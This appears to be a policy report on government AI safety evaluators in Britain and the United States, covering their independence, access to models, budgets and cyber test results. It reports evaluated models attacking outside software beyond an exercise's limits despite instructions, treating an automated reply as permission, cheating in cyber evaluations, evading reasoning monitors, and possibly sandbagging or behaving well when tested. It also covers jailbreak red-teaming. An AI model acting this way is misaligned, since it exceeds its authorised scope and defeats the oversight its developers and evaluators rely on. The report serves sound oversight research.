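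The report on GLM-5.2 was more balanced. CAISI, as the centre was then called, described the model's safeguards as "mixed". They blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models' safeguards did, and they didn't stop the model from helping to develop cyber-attacks. But GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison, and harder to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it processed. An evaluator that only wanted to discredit Chinese models could have left out these favourable findings.

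The centre also compared the best American and Chinese models over time on a single scale. NIST (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of the tasks, a model 400 points ahead solves about 91%. NDTV complained that the centre had revealed little about how it evaluates models, but the full GLM-5.2 assessment has appendices on its tests and methods.

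For Kimi K3, the two governments' institutes used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. It measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. They also used the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI had used to compare open and closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* gives the results:

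| | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 28.5 of 32 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did nothing to stop it. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards. This was a sensible way to compare abilities, though it might look like unequal treatment, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. But with the safeguards off, the results exaggerate what an ordinary customer could do with the American models.

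The report came out while the administration was debating whether to restrict Chinese models, and its results didn't clearly favour one policy. Straight Arrow reports that the Commerce Department, which oversees the centre, had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a list that would have required Americans to get a licence to use their software. The finding that Kimi K3 would help with attacks supports a restriction, but the finding that it is far behind American models makes the danger look less urgent. David Sacks, who opposed the restrictions, said they would mainly protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition.

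The same figures could have supported an alarming report about American models, which took full control of the target in nearly half of the tasks. But Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the published comparison averaged the American models' results and didn't name the models. Readers could therefore learn how dangerous Kimi K3 was, but not which American model was the most dangerous.

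This has innocent explanations. The centre can download a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone, whereas its agreements with American developers may limit what it can disclose. Other researchers can download the model too and repeat the tests, so a false result would be fairly easy to expose. But repeating the tests can't correct a biased choice of which results to publish. Suppose the centre tested five American and five Chinese models, found three dangerous ones in each group and published only the Chinese results. Every published figure would be correct, but readers couldn't know that just as many American models were dangerous.

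### AISI and Britain's agreements with developers

The British government wants investment from the companies whose models AISI tests. When it renamed AISI in February 2025, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That July it signed a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI, which agreed to explore investing in British data centres and other infrastructure. The memorandum also covered using OpenAI's models in government and sharing technical information with AISI.

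Such an agreement may well help AISI, which has no legal right to test a model, because a company that wants government business has a reason to cooperate. But it also makes criticism riskier. If AISI publishes a damaging report, ministers may worry about losing a data centre as well as about the model, and the company can become less helpful without breaking any law. DSIT both signed the memorandum and ran AISI. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office separates it from DSIT, but ministers in the same government still want the investment.

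There is no public sign that ministers have asked AISI to soften a finding because of these agreements. The blunt letter its directors sent to Burnham in November 2026 would be surprising from an institute under orders to reassure people. However, the letter was about the whole industry, and a general warning does a government less harm than a damaging finding about a company that is deciding where to invest.

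Britain's rivalry with China is weaker than America's, and AISI's part in the Kimi K3 report gives some assurance that the American centre didn't invent the results. But Britain and the United States are allies, so AISI isn't neutral between American and Chinese companies. It also depends on American goodwill, as a White House request about British testers showed in 2026.

### Influence, secrecy and opposite biases

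Some people argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. The centre has a small budget, and it previously lacked influence, which limited the good its independence could do. The Wall Street Journal reported that a national-security memo in June left it out of a section on AI threats, and NDTV noted that it was missing from Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software flaws.

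The centre could advise the White House without taking orders from it about what to publish. Moving closer to decisions makes the centre easier to control politically, so its independence needs more protection. The public can currently see the risk to that independence more easily than any gain in influence, though useful advice to a president may leave no public trace.

Semafor defends secrecy by arguing that the tests' practical value is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, especially in cyber-attacks and cyber-defence, and that a government would want to keep this private. This is a good reason to hide a working attack or an unpatched flaw, but not to hide which models must be tested or how officials decide. Homeland Security Newswire argues that narrow restrictions on dangerous details would be enough. Semafor concedes that secret tests inspire little confidence,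 and points out that governments don't approve medicines by secret methods.

A biased government test could also be useful if its bias differs from the developer's. Suppose the developer's tests miss 30% of dangerous models and the government's miss 40%. If the misses are unrelated, only 12% get past both, so even a rather poor government test catches more than half of the dangerous models that the developer missed. If the government misses every model that the developer misses, 30% still get through.

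A biased public evaluator is therefore more useful when its interests differ from the company's. Security officials who fear blame for a cyber-attack have a reason to look for dangers that a developer would prefer to ignore. But officials who want American companies to win the AI race may overlook the same problems as the companies. David Sacks and other White House advisers warned in June that overzealous testing could slow the release of models and hinder innovation, an argument that developers might also have made.

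Political bias is also harder to correct for than a developer's bias, because it can change direction quickly. Readers know that a developer wants its model to look safe and can discount its claims accordingly. But the administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, and in September Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. A reader of a CAISI report would have to know which view prevailed when officials approved it.

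In June OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and it discussed with officials the importance of preserving the centre's power. The company may value a competent outside check, and it may also have preferred civilians it knew to security officials who might delay its products. Developers' support can protect an evaluator from politicians, but the evaluator may then hesitate to upset the developers.

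### What a law could protect

On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, absorb or redirect by executive order.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum for 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment to settle the figure later. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year, so the centre would still depend on political support. In September FedScoop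 reported that ten House members, including Obernolte, had urged their leaders to take up AI legislation as soon as possible. The House was about to begin a recess lasting until after the midterm elections.

A legal basis alone would not have kept Burns in the post. A fixed term would help a director resist pressure to be loyal, especially if it outlasted the president who made the appointment. But presidents have dismissed FBI directors before their ten-year terms ended. The law would also need to limit the grounds for dismissal, which may be difficult in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such a limit for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a financial regulator. CAISI has no regulatory powers, so a court might treat its director differently.

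A duty to publish would deal most directly with the events of 2026. It could require the centre to list every model it tests, wherever the developer is based, and to release a summary by a fixed date. The list would show whether the centre was testing American models without reporting the results. Secret details could go into a classified annex, as the five senators suggested for the administration's answer to their letter. Someone outside the administration would have to enforce the duty, because the Protect Democracy Project had a legal claim and an agreement and still didn't get the key documents.

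Publication would do less to counter the government's wish for investment or the evaluator's need for developers' goodwill. A legal right of access, like the AI Office's, would let the evaluator test a company's model without having to please the company. Keeping the evaluator out of the department that negotiates investment would remove one obvious conflict, although ministers could still put pressure on it through the cabinet.

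Waiting periods for staff moving between AI developers and government evaluators, like those proposed for private auditors, would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but they would also deter some of the few people who know how to test a frontier model. Barring staff from testing a former employer's models would deter fewer of them than a ban on hiring from developers, and it would have allowed Burns to run the centre while someone else evaluated Anthropic's models.

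## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

Premise 4 also includes the claim that a government evaluator can get the access needed for the work. Governments have some useful secrets, but the developer of a closed model controls nearly all information about it.

### What the developer knows

| What the developer has | What an outsider without it may miss |
|---|---|
| The weights | Abilities and hidden behaviour that ordinary questions don't bring out |
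| The training data | Which dangerous subjects the model has studied, and therefore what to test |
| Intermediate versions | What the model would do before its final training taught it to refuse |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer | Whether the model failed because it couldn't do the task or because it chose not to |
| Usage logs | How people misuse the model in practice |
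| Incident records | Failures and near misses that never became public |
| The design of the safeguards | Weak points in the filters that check questions and answers |

Small pieces of information can change how an evaluator interprets a result. Suppose a model gives a useless answer to a question about a toxin. The model may lack knowledge of the subject, or the developer may have told it to avoid the subject in its standing instructions. An evaluator who has read those instructions can tell which explanation is more likely.

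A developer can sometimes help evaluators without revealing much. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). This gave METR some reassurance, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

Unlike the rest of the list, usage logs and incident records can't be reconstructed from the model itself. An evaluator with a full copy of the weights still wouldn't know what customers asked last month. In October 2026 the British government promised to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. That could give officials a legal right to some of these records, depending on which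 companies the law covers.

### What a government knows

Intelligence agencies may know that a particular group wants a biological weapon and which step is holding it up. A government evaluator could then test whether a model helps with that step, while a developer without the intelligence would have to guess which steps matter. Governments also employ people who have worked on real weapons. When AISI took its present name in February 2025, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said AISI would work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. The public can't see how much secret knowledge has reached AISI's tests.

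Developers also know something about these subjects. They can hire biologists and security researchers, and they may see a criminal's methods in their logs before any intelligence agency hears of them. The government's advantage is probably greatest for nuclear and biological weapons and for attacks by other states.

A government evaluator can also compare rival companies' models before release and with their safeguards off, which the companies are unlikely to let each other do. AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, a think tank. In April 2026 the UK government told business leaders in an open letter that AISI had found Anthropic's Mythos substantially better at cyber-attacks than any model it had assessed before. Anthropic could have tested its rivals' models only in their public versions.

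A private evaluator that works with several developers can also make such comparisons, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The secret information is the only one of these advantages that has to come from a state, and a state could share it with private evaluators who hold security clearances.

Using secret knowledge to test a model could expose that knowledge. The model usually runs on the developer's computers, so the developer's logs could record the questions. A question about one obscure step in making a weapon could reveal what intelligence agencies know.

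### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how long the evaluator has. They combine these into three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with intermediate versions, versions without safety training, and reasoning traces | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the responses of the safety filters | Adds the model's internal computations and full access to the filters |
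| Information | Standing instructions, subjects covered in training, brief statements about internal tests, and the design of safeguards | Adds the methods of internal tests and the settings used after release | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full reports of internal tests |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What the evaluator can conclude | Whether there are obvious weaknesses | How well safeguards resist targeted attacks, with a better estimate of what the model can do | The most accurate estimate of the model's abilities, and whether the developer's own results hold up |
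| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Models whose release depends on the result |

Suppose a model refuses every request for help with a nerve agent. At AL1, the evaluator can conclude that the requests it tried don't work, and can test a version without safety training for knowledge of the chemistry. At AL2, it can fine-tune the model on chemistry problems and see whether the model then gives useful help. At AL3, it can also look for internal signs that the model is "sandbagging", or deliberately performing below its ability.

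The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues think their levels match three standards of access in the code, but they accept that others may read it differently.

Evaluators have often had less access than even AL1 calls for. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while AL1 calls for four working weeks. At the other end of the scale, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model by January 2026. Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI may have changed that, since Goodfire specialises in models' internal workings.

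Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers to provide, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. Companies have also provided parts of it before. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, gave AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, with details of the design and known weaknesses. But a company that has provided some parts separately may still find it hard to provide all of them for every important release.

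More of one kind of access can't always make up for less of another. Even after reading a full description of the training data, an evaluator may be unable to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior) by asking the model questions. Internal test reports also help little if the evaluator has no time to read them.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to Charnock and colleagues, it also recommends giving evaluators, where relevant, the model's standing instructions, information about its training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

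Under AEF-1, the access an evaluator needs depends on what it wants to claim. Checking whether a chatbot refuses an ordinary user's dangerous requests takes much less access than showing that the model could not help an expert build a weapon. The standard's weakness is that a developer and an evaluator can disagree about what is "sufficient", and it doesn't specify when each method is necessary. The access levels would help, since an evaluator that reported "AL1, but with only five days" would tell readers what it had been unable to do.

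### Why time and query limits matter

Developers can limit how much time an evaluator has and how many queries it can send. These limits determine how rare a failure the evaluator can detect.

Suppose each run of a model fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − p)^n. For 100 runs, it is 5% when *p* is about 3%. An evaluator that sees no failures in 100 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

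To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 500 runs, the evaluator needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/500) ≈ 1,497

or about 1,500 runs.

| Runs | Highest failure rate still plausible if none fails | Chance of seeing a 1-in-500 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 18% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | Over 99.9% |

Even a failure that occurs once in 500 runs would occur 2,000 times a day in a model that received a million similar requests a day.

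Many tests now give a model a long task instead of a single question. If each run takes two hours and the developer allows ten at once, the evaluator can complete five runs an hour, and 1,500 runs take twelve and a half days without a break. If the evaluator has one week and spends the first three days setting up and fixing its software, it can finish 480 runs and has a 62% chance of seeing the failure. With 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, and the same three days of preparation, it can finish 3,000 runs and will almost certainly see the failure.

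Allowing an evaluator twenty runs at once instead of ten would let them complete as many runs as doubling the time would, but it wouldn't give them time to design a new test after an unexpected result. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing methods.

Grey-box access can sometimes replace a large number of runs. If the failure is answering "yes" when the model should say "no", an evaluator who can see the word probabilities may be able to read a 0.2% chance of "yes" from one query. This is much harder for a long task, because the model can fail in many different ways over hundreds of steps.

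The calculation also applies only to the situations that the evaluator tests. A model could pass 1,500 runs of one request and fail every time somebody worded it differently. It might also recognise that it was being tested and behave well in every run. Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Repeating the same tests would not rule out either problem, so an evaluator would need to design better tests or examine the model's internals.

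### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can help confirm safety claims and add expertise "in appropriate contexts". Developers have several reasons to limit those contexts.

AI developers worry that giving evaluators more access could lead to theft of their models. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and structure, and that white-box access might let an evaluator reconstruct some of the weights. Anyone who obtained all the weights could run the model without safeguards. A version without safety training is dangerous even if nobody steals it, because a dishonest evaluator could use it to plan a real cyber-attack.

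Developers also worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets to rivals. This worry is strongest about government evaluators, because they see many companies' models and often hire from those companies. Findings can also be dangerous, because attackers can use a report on how to get around a model's safeguards until the developer fixes the weakness.

Outside testing also takes up employees' time and can delay a release. If each week of delay costs $100 million, as in the earlier example, a delay of 20 business days costs $400 million. The developer can avoid the delay by letting outsiders start before the model is finished, but the model may then change so much before release that their results no longer apply.

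| Worry | Arrangement | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Evaluators work on the developer's premises, or connect to the model while the weights stay on its servers | The developer can watch the tests and may learn the questions |
| Loss of trade secrets | Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, and access only to what each person's job requires | People remember what they have seen |
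| Leaks of dangerous findings | Secure reading rooms, records of who opened each file, and redacted reports | Readers can't check the missing evidence |
| Staff time | One contact person and standard terms | The company still has to supervise the work |

A secure enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a computer, could let an evaluator's test run on a developer's model without either party seeing the other's secrets. A government could then use classified questions without showing them to the company. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools need to become more efficient for very large computations.

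They conclude that developers can probably manage the risks of wider access, because other industries use similar precautions and AI companies already volunteer for some outside assessments. This argument by analogy is reasonable, but they don't estimate how often such precautions fail. A leaked audit file usually harms one company and its customers, while a stolen frontier model could harm far more people, so caution is most justified when giving access to the weights. Security is a weak reason to limit testing time, because an evaluator that already has black-box access can steal little more in four weeks than in one, and release schedules better explain why some tests last only a week.

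### AISI loses access in September 2026

On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of the few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The United States had just barred foreigners from using either model. The ban covered foreign employees of American AI companies, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing a Financial Times report. In August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent review of what losing access to the newest models would mean for Britain.

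Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and AISI was not among them. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Only days earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but Minval Politika says this was unconfirmed. Anthropic declined to comment, though it had said it was working with the American government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

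AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, explained the episode in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. AISI had therefore not been singled out, but Britain still couldn't test a model that Anthropic presented as its most advanced for cyber security. AISI couldn't buy access either, because the model wasn't on general sale.

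The problem then affected OpenAI too. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays Politico's report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. It also relays a senior American official's defence of the request: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If this was already the policy, American testers had presumably finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it.

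If waiting for the Americans delays AISI's testing until a model is on sale, AISI can no longer warn the developer before release and may have to test the public version with its safeguards on. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only the US government would review frontier AI. CAISI had largely stopped publishing, so in that case the public might have heard nothing about these models from any government evaluator.

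### Access returns in October

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports him saying that the government had worked with the United States and the developers to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the result as a reversal of American policy.

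It is unclear how much access AISI lost or regained. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1, and that the announcement did not list every model under test. Narayan named only one model, and it came from Google, a company not mentioned in the reports of the White House request. His statement therefore doesn't show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

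### What voluntary access is worth to Britain

Britain has gained a lot from voluntary access. It let AISI test dozens of models, compare competitors and find weaknesses in their safeguards, and developers could cooperate without fearing a fine. AISI's skill also gives developers and the American government a reason to keep it involved, which may have helped in October.

But access depends on the US government as well as the developer's consent. AISI described its arrangements with the companies as long-standing, but they did not protect its access when the White House stepped in. Asked how long the new understanding would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Access also seems least dependable for the models Britain has most reason to test, because the United States is most protective of models that are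 good at cyber-attacks.

A British law might not solve this. In July 2025 a minister, Feryal Clark, was asked whether AISI would get statutory powers and replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Parliament could still require a test before a company sells a model in Britain, and a developer that wanted British customers would have a reason to comply. But such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't selling it in Britain, even though an attacker who obtained the model could have used it against British targets. If the US government forbade a test that the British government required, the company would have to disobey one of them or stay out of the British market.

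Building its own models would give Britain more control but would be very expensive. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity and has sovereign control of only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. Even if a developer handed over its weights, AISI might have to run them on computers controlled by a foreign company. Open-weight models are the exception on access because AISI can download them without anyone's permission.

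Countries without a capable evaluator are in an even weaker position. In November, Burnham offered them AISI's expertise, according to the Prime Minister's Office. If they accept, their knowledge of closed American models will depend on Britain's access, which depends on the companies and the US government.

Access before release may also come too late. According to Inc. Russia, AISI warned Burnham in a November letter that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. A model can do harm during those months, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. AISI plans to draft voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models and for openness about automated AI research. Much of the data in its letter came from the developers' own internal assessments, so its warning relied on what the companies had chosen to share.

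## Money, staff and results of government testing

Premise 4 also requires that a government evaluator can acquire the skill to test frontier models. That takes money and people, and AISI has much more of both than CAISI. But a well-funded team can still find nothing useful, so the results of government tests matter more than the budgets.

### Budgets and pay

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to the Associated Press. That would give AISI about $80 million, or £60 million, a year. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts the British government's backing for AISI at £360 million but doesn't say how many years that covers. At £60 million a year, the money would last six years.

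Anthropic expects to put $200 million a year into its programme with Accenture, which is 20 times CAISI's budget and two and a half times AISI's.

In June 2023 AISI's parent department had a single AI researcher, and within a year AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. A budget of £60 million is about £600,000 per employee, so most of it presumably goes on things other than salaries, such as computing and grants.

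CAISSI can afford far fewer people. Stein and colleagues put the average US salary for a deep-learning engineer in 2024 at $150,000 to $182,000, depending on the source. At those rates, $10 million would pay for 55 to 67 engineers, with nothing left for computers or offices. Leading developers can also offer company shares, which a government can't.

Governments therefore have to recruit people who want something other than the highest salary. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old who leads an AISI red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. A government may find a few dozen such people, but finding several hundred would be harder.

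CAISI stretches its budget by working with private firms, and one such partnership gave it a test that it might have struggled to build alone. The DualChem benchmark, which it developed with Scale, has 600 chemistry questions, and Scale has used it to test about 30 frontier models, FedScoop reports. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway.

The AI Office is harder to compare with either institute. As a regulator, it needs lawyers and policy staff as well as people who can test a model, so its total headcount would be a poor measure of its technical strength.

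### How many staff would be enough?

Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. They divided the number of people who do comparable work at American regulators by the revenue of the industry they oversee, then multiplied by $25 billion, the revenue of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

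For medical devices, 1,207 staff oversee an industry with about $185 billion in revenue, or 6.5 staff per billion dollars. At that ratio, an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue would need about 163 staff, which Stein and colleagues widened to a range of 100 to 200.

| Audits of | Relevant public staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Equivalent for AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security at nuclear plants | 36 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
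| Aircraft | 1,822 | 29 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.2 | Fewer than 30 |
| Radio-frequency devices | 8 | 0.2 | Fewer than 30 |

One could use this method to justify almost any number between a handful and 2,000. Stein and colleagues arrive at hundreds because they think AI resembles the industries at the top of the table, where harm to outsiders could be severe and public bodies do much of the auditing.

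The nuclear figure is the least convincing. It implies industry revenue of only about $540 million, because Stein and colleagues used sales of cyber security for the plants rather than the whole nuclear power industry's revenue, which would have given a far lower ratio. The actual American programme needs only 36 people, about a third of AISI's staff.

Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of tests. If the AI industry grew to $100 billion, the estimated number of staff would quadruple, even if the same few companies released the same number of models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their figures a first, rough estimate.

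They checked the result by estimating the work needed to evaluate one model. If the risks turned out to be high, they expected an evaluator to need 10 to 100 people for a month on each of four tasks: expert attempts to misuse the model, tests of what it can do with extra tools, studies of how people interact with it, and studies of its effects on society. That adds up to 40 to 400 person-months per model, so an evaluator that tested one new model a month would need 40 to 400 people for these tasks alone.

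This second method is more persuasive because it counts the work directly, though its inputs are still guesses. AISI's 100 employees are towards the lower end of the range it gives, and not all of them test models. CAISI could barely hire enough people to reach the bottom of the range even if it spent its whole budget on salaries.

### Mythos and the simulated network attack

One of AISI's main tests of cyber ability is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed 6 of 10. These figures come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that reported AISI's results but could not check them against the original.

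Ten attempts with each version are too few to show that the later one was better. If the two were equally good, the later version would still get six or more of the nine successes in 20 attempts about 18% of the time. The results are stronger evidence that the model could sometimes complete the whole attack.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, and they confirmed the developer's judgement. The confirmation was still useful because a company may attract attention by exaggerating its product's power, and AISI had no product to promote.

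Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks, and that AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

High scores need checking, however. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for an attack it couldn't carry out, unless somebody examines the record of what it did. These checks take staff time, so a shortage of staff can make a test less reliable in this way too.

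### Attacks that nobody asked for

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would stay within the limits of a security exercise or attack software outside it by inserting harmful code into a project that other people rely on. The whole exercise was a simulation, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyber-attacks.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly what was in scope.

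OpenAI was more reassuring in its safety overview of the same model, where it said its own tests showed that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In its announcement, OpenAI also praised the model for "respecting task boundaries", as quoted in Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

Both accounts could be right. Suppose that 95% of a developer's tests are ordinary tasks and 5% are long cyber tasks, and use AISI's rates for the cyber tasks:

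| Share of runs with a violation | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks (hypothetical) | 4% | 2% |
| Cyber tasks | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Average over all tests | 4.1% | 3.4% |

The newer model is better on average but nearly five times worse at the cyber tasks. Someone who read only the average would miss the change that matters most to a potential victim. AISI's test therefore added important information to OpenAI's summary without disproving it.

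More favourably, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, whereas a human supervisor might have refused. Astra sometimes treated the automated reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI's main reservation was that Astra might have behaved differently because it had detected signs of a simulation, though the institute thought similar behaviour was possible outside one.

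OpenAI had also found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when testers told them to try. AISI's exercise did not address this danger. A public test can correct a developer's report on one point without replacing the report.

AISI published its result on 28 September, after Astra's release. OpenAI may have learned of the result earlier, but the public had only the company's account when customers began using the model.

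### A network meant to last until 2027

AISI spent five months building a harder simulated network, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker to find.

On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

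The test confirmed OpenAI's view that both models had reached the company's Critical level for cyber-attacks. It also went further than *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, which found that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI called its own network hardened, but the two evaluators may have used the word differently.

Irregular's results also suggest caution about AISI's, because GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. AISI's network had automated protection but no security team watching it, so the test hardly measured whether people would have caught the model. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably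 break into any well-defended organisation.

AISI also made a configuration error that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended, although they still had no login details. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's acknowledgement that the models had in effect started from inside a compromised network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error doesn't explain why the newer models did better. But because of the error, the test provides little evidence of whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

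A typical successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the 23 successful runs together cost roughly $7,000. The five months of skilled work that went into the network must have cost far more. For tests of this kind, skilled people seem to be scarcer than computing power.

AISI has found that models appear more capable when evaluators let them use more computing, so an evaluator that limits computing to save money may underestimate the danger. Fine-tuning a large model or studying its internals also takes much more computing than ordinary use.

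The Zero Energy test took five months to build, and a model on sale within the same year solved it on every attempt. An evaluator with 100 employees therefore can't reuse the same tests for years, and needs some of its staff to design the next test while others run the current one.

### Weaknesses that developers fixed

AISI also attacks developers' safeguards. The Indian Express reports that AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026. Davies said the companies try to fix what his team finds and report back.

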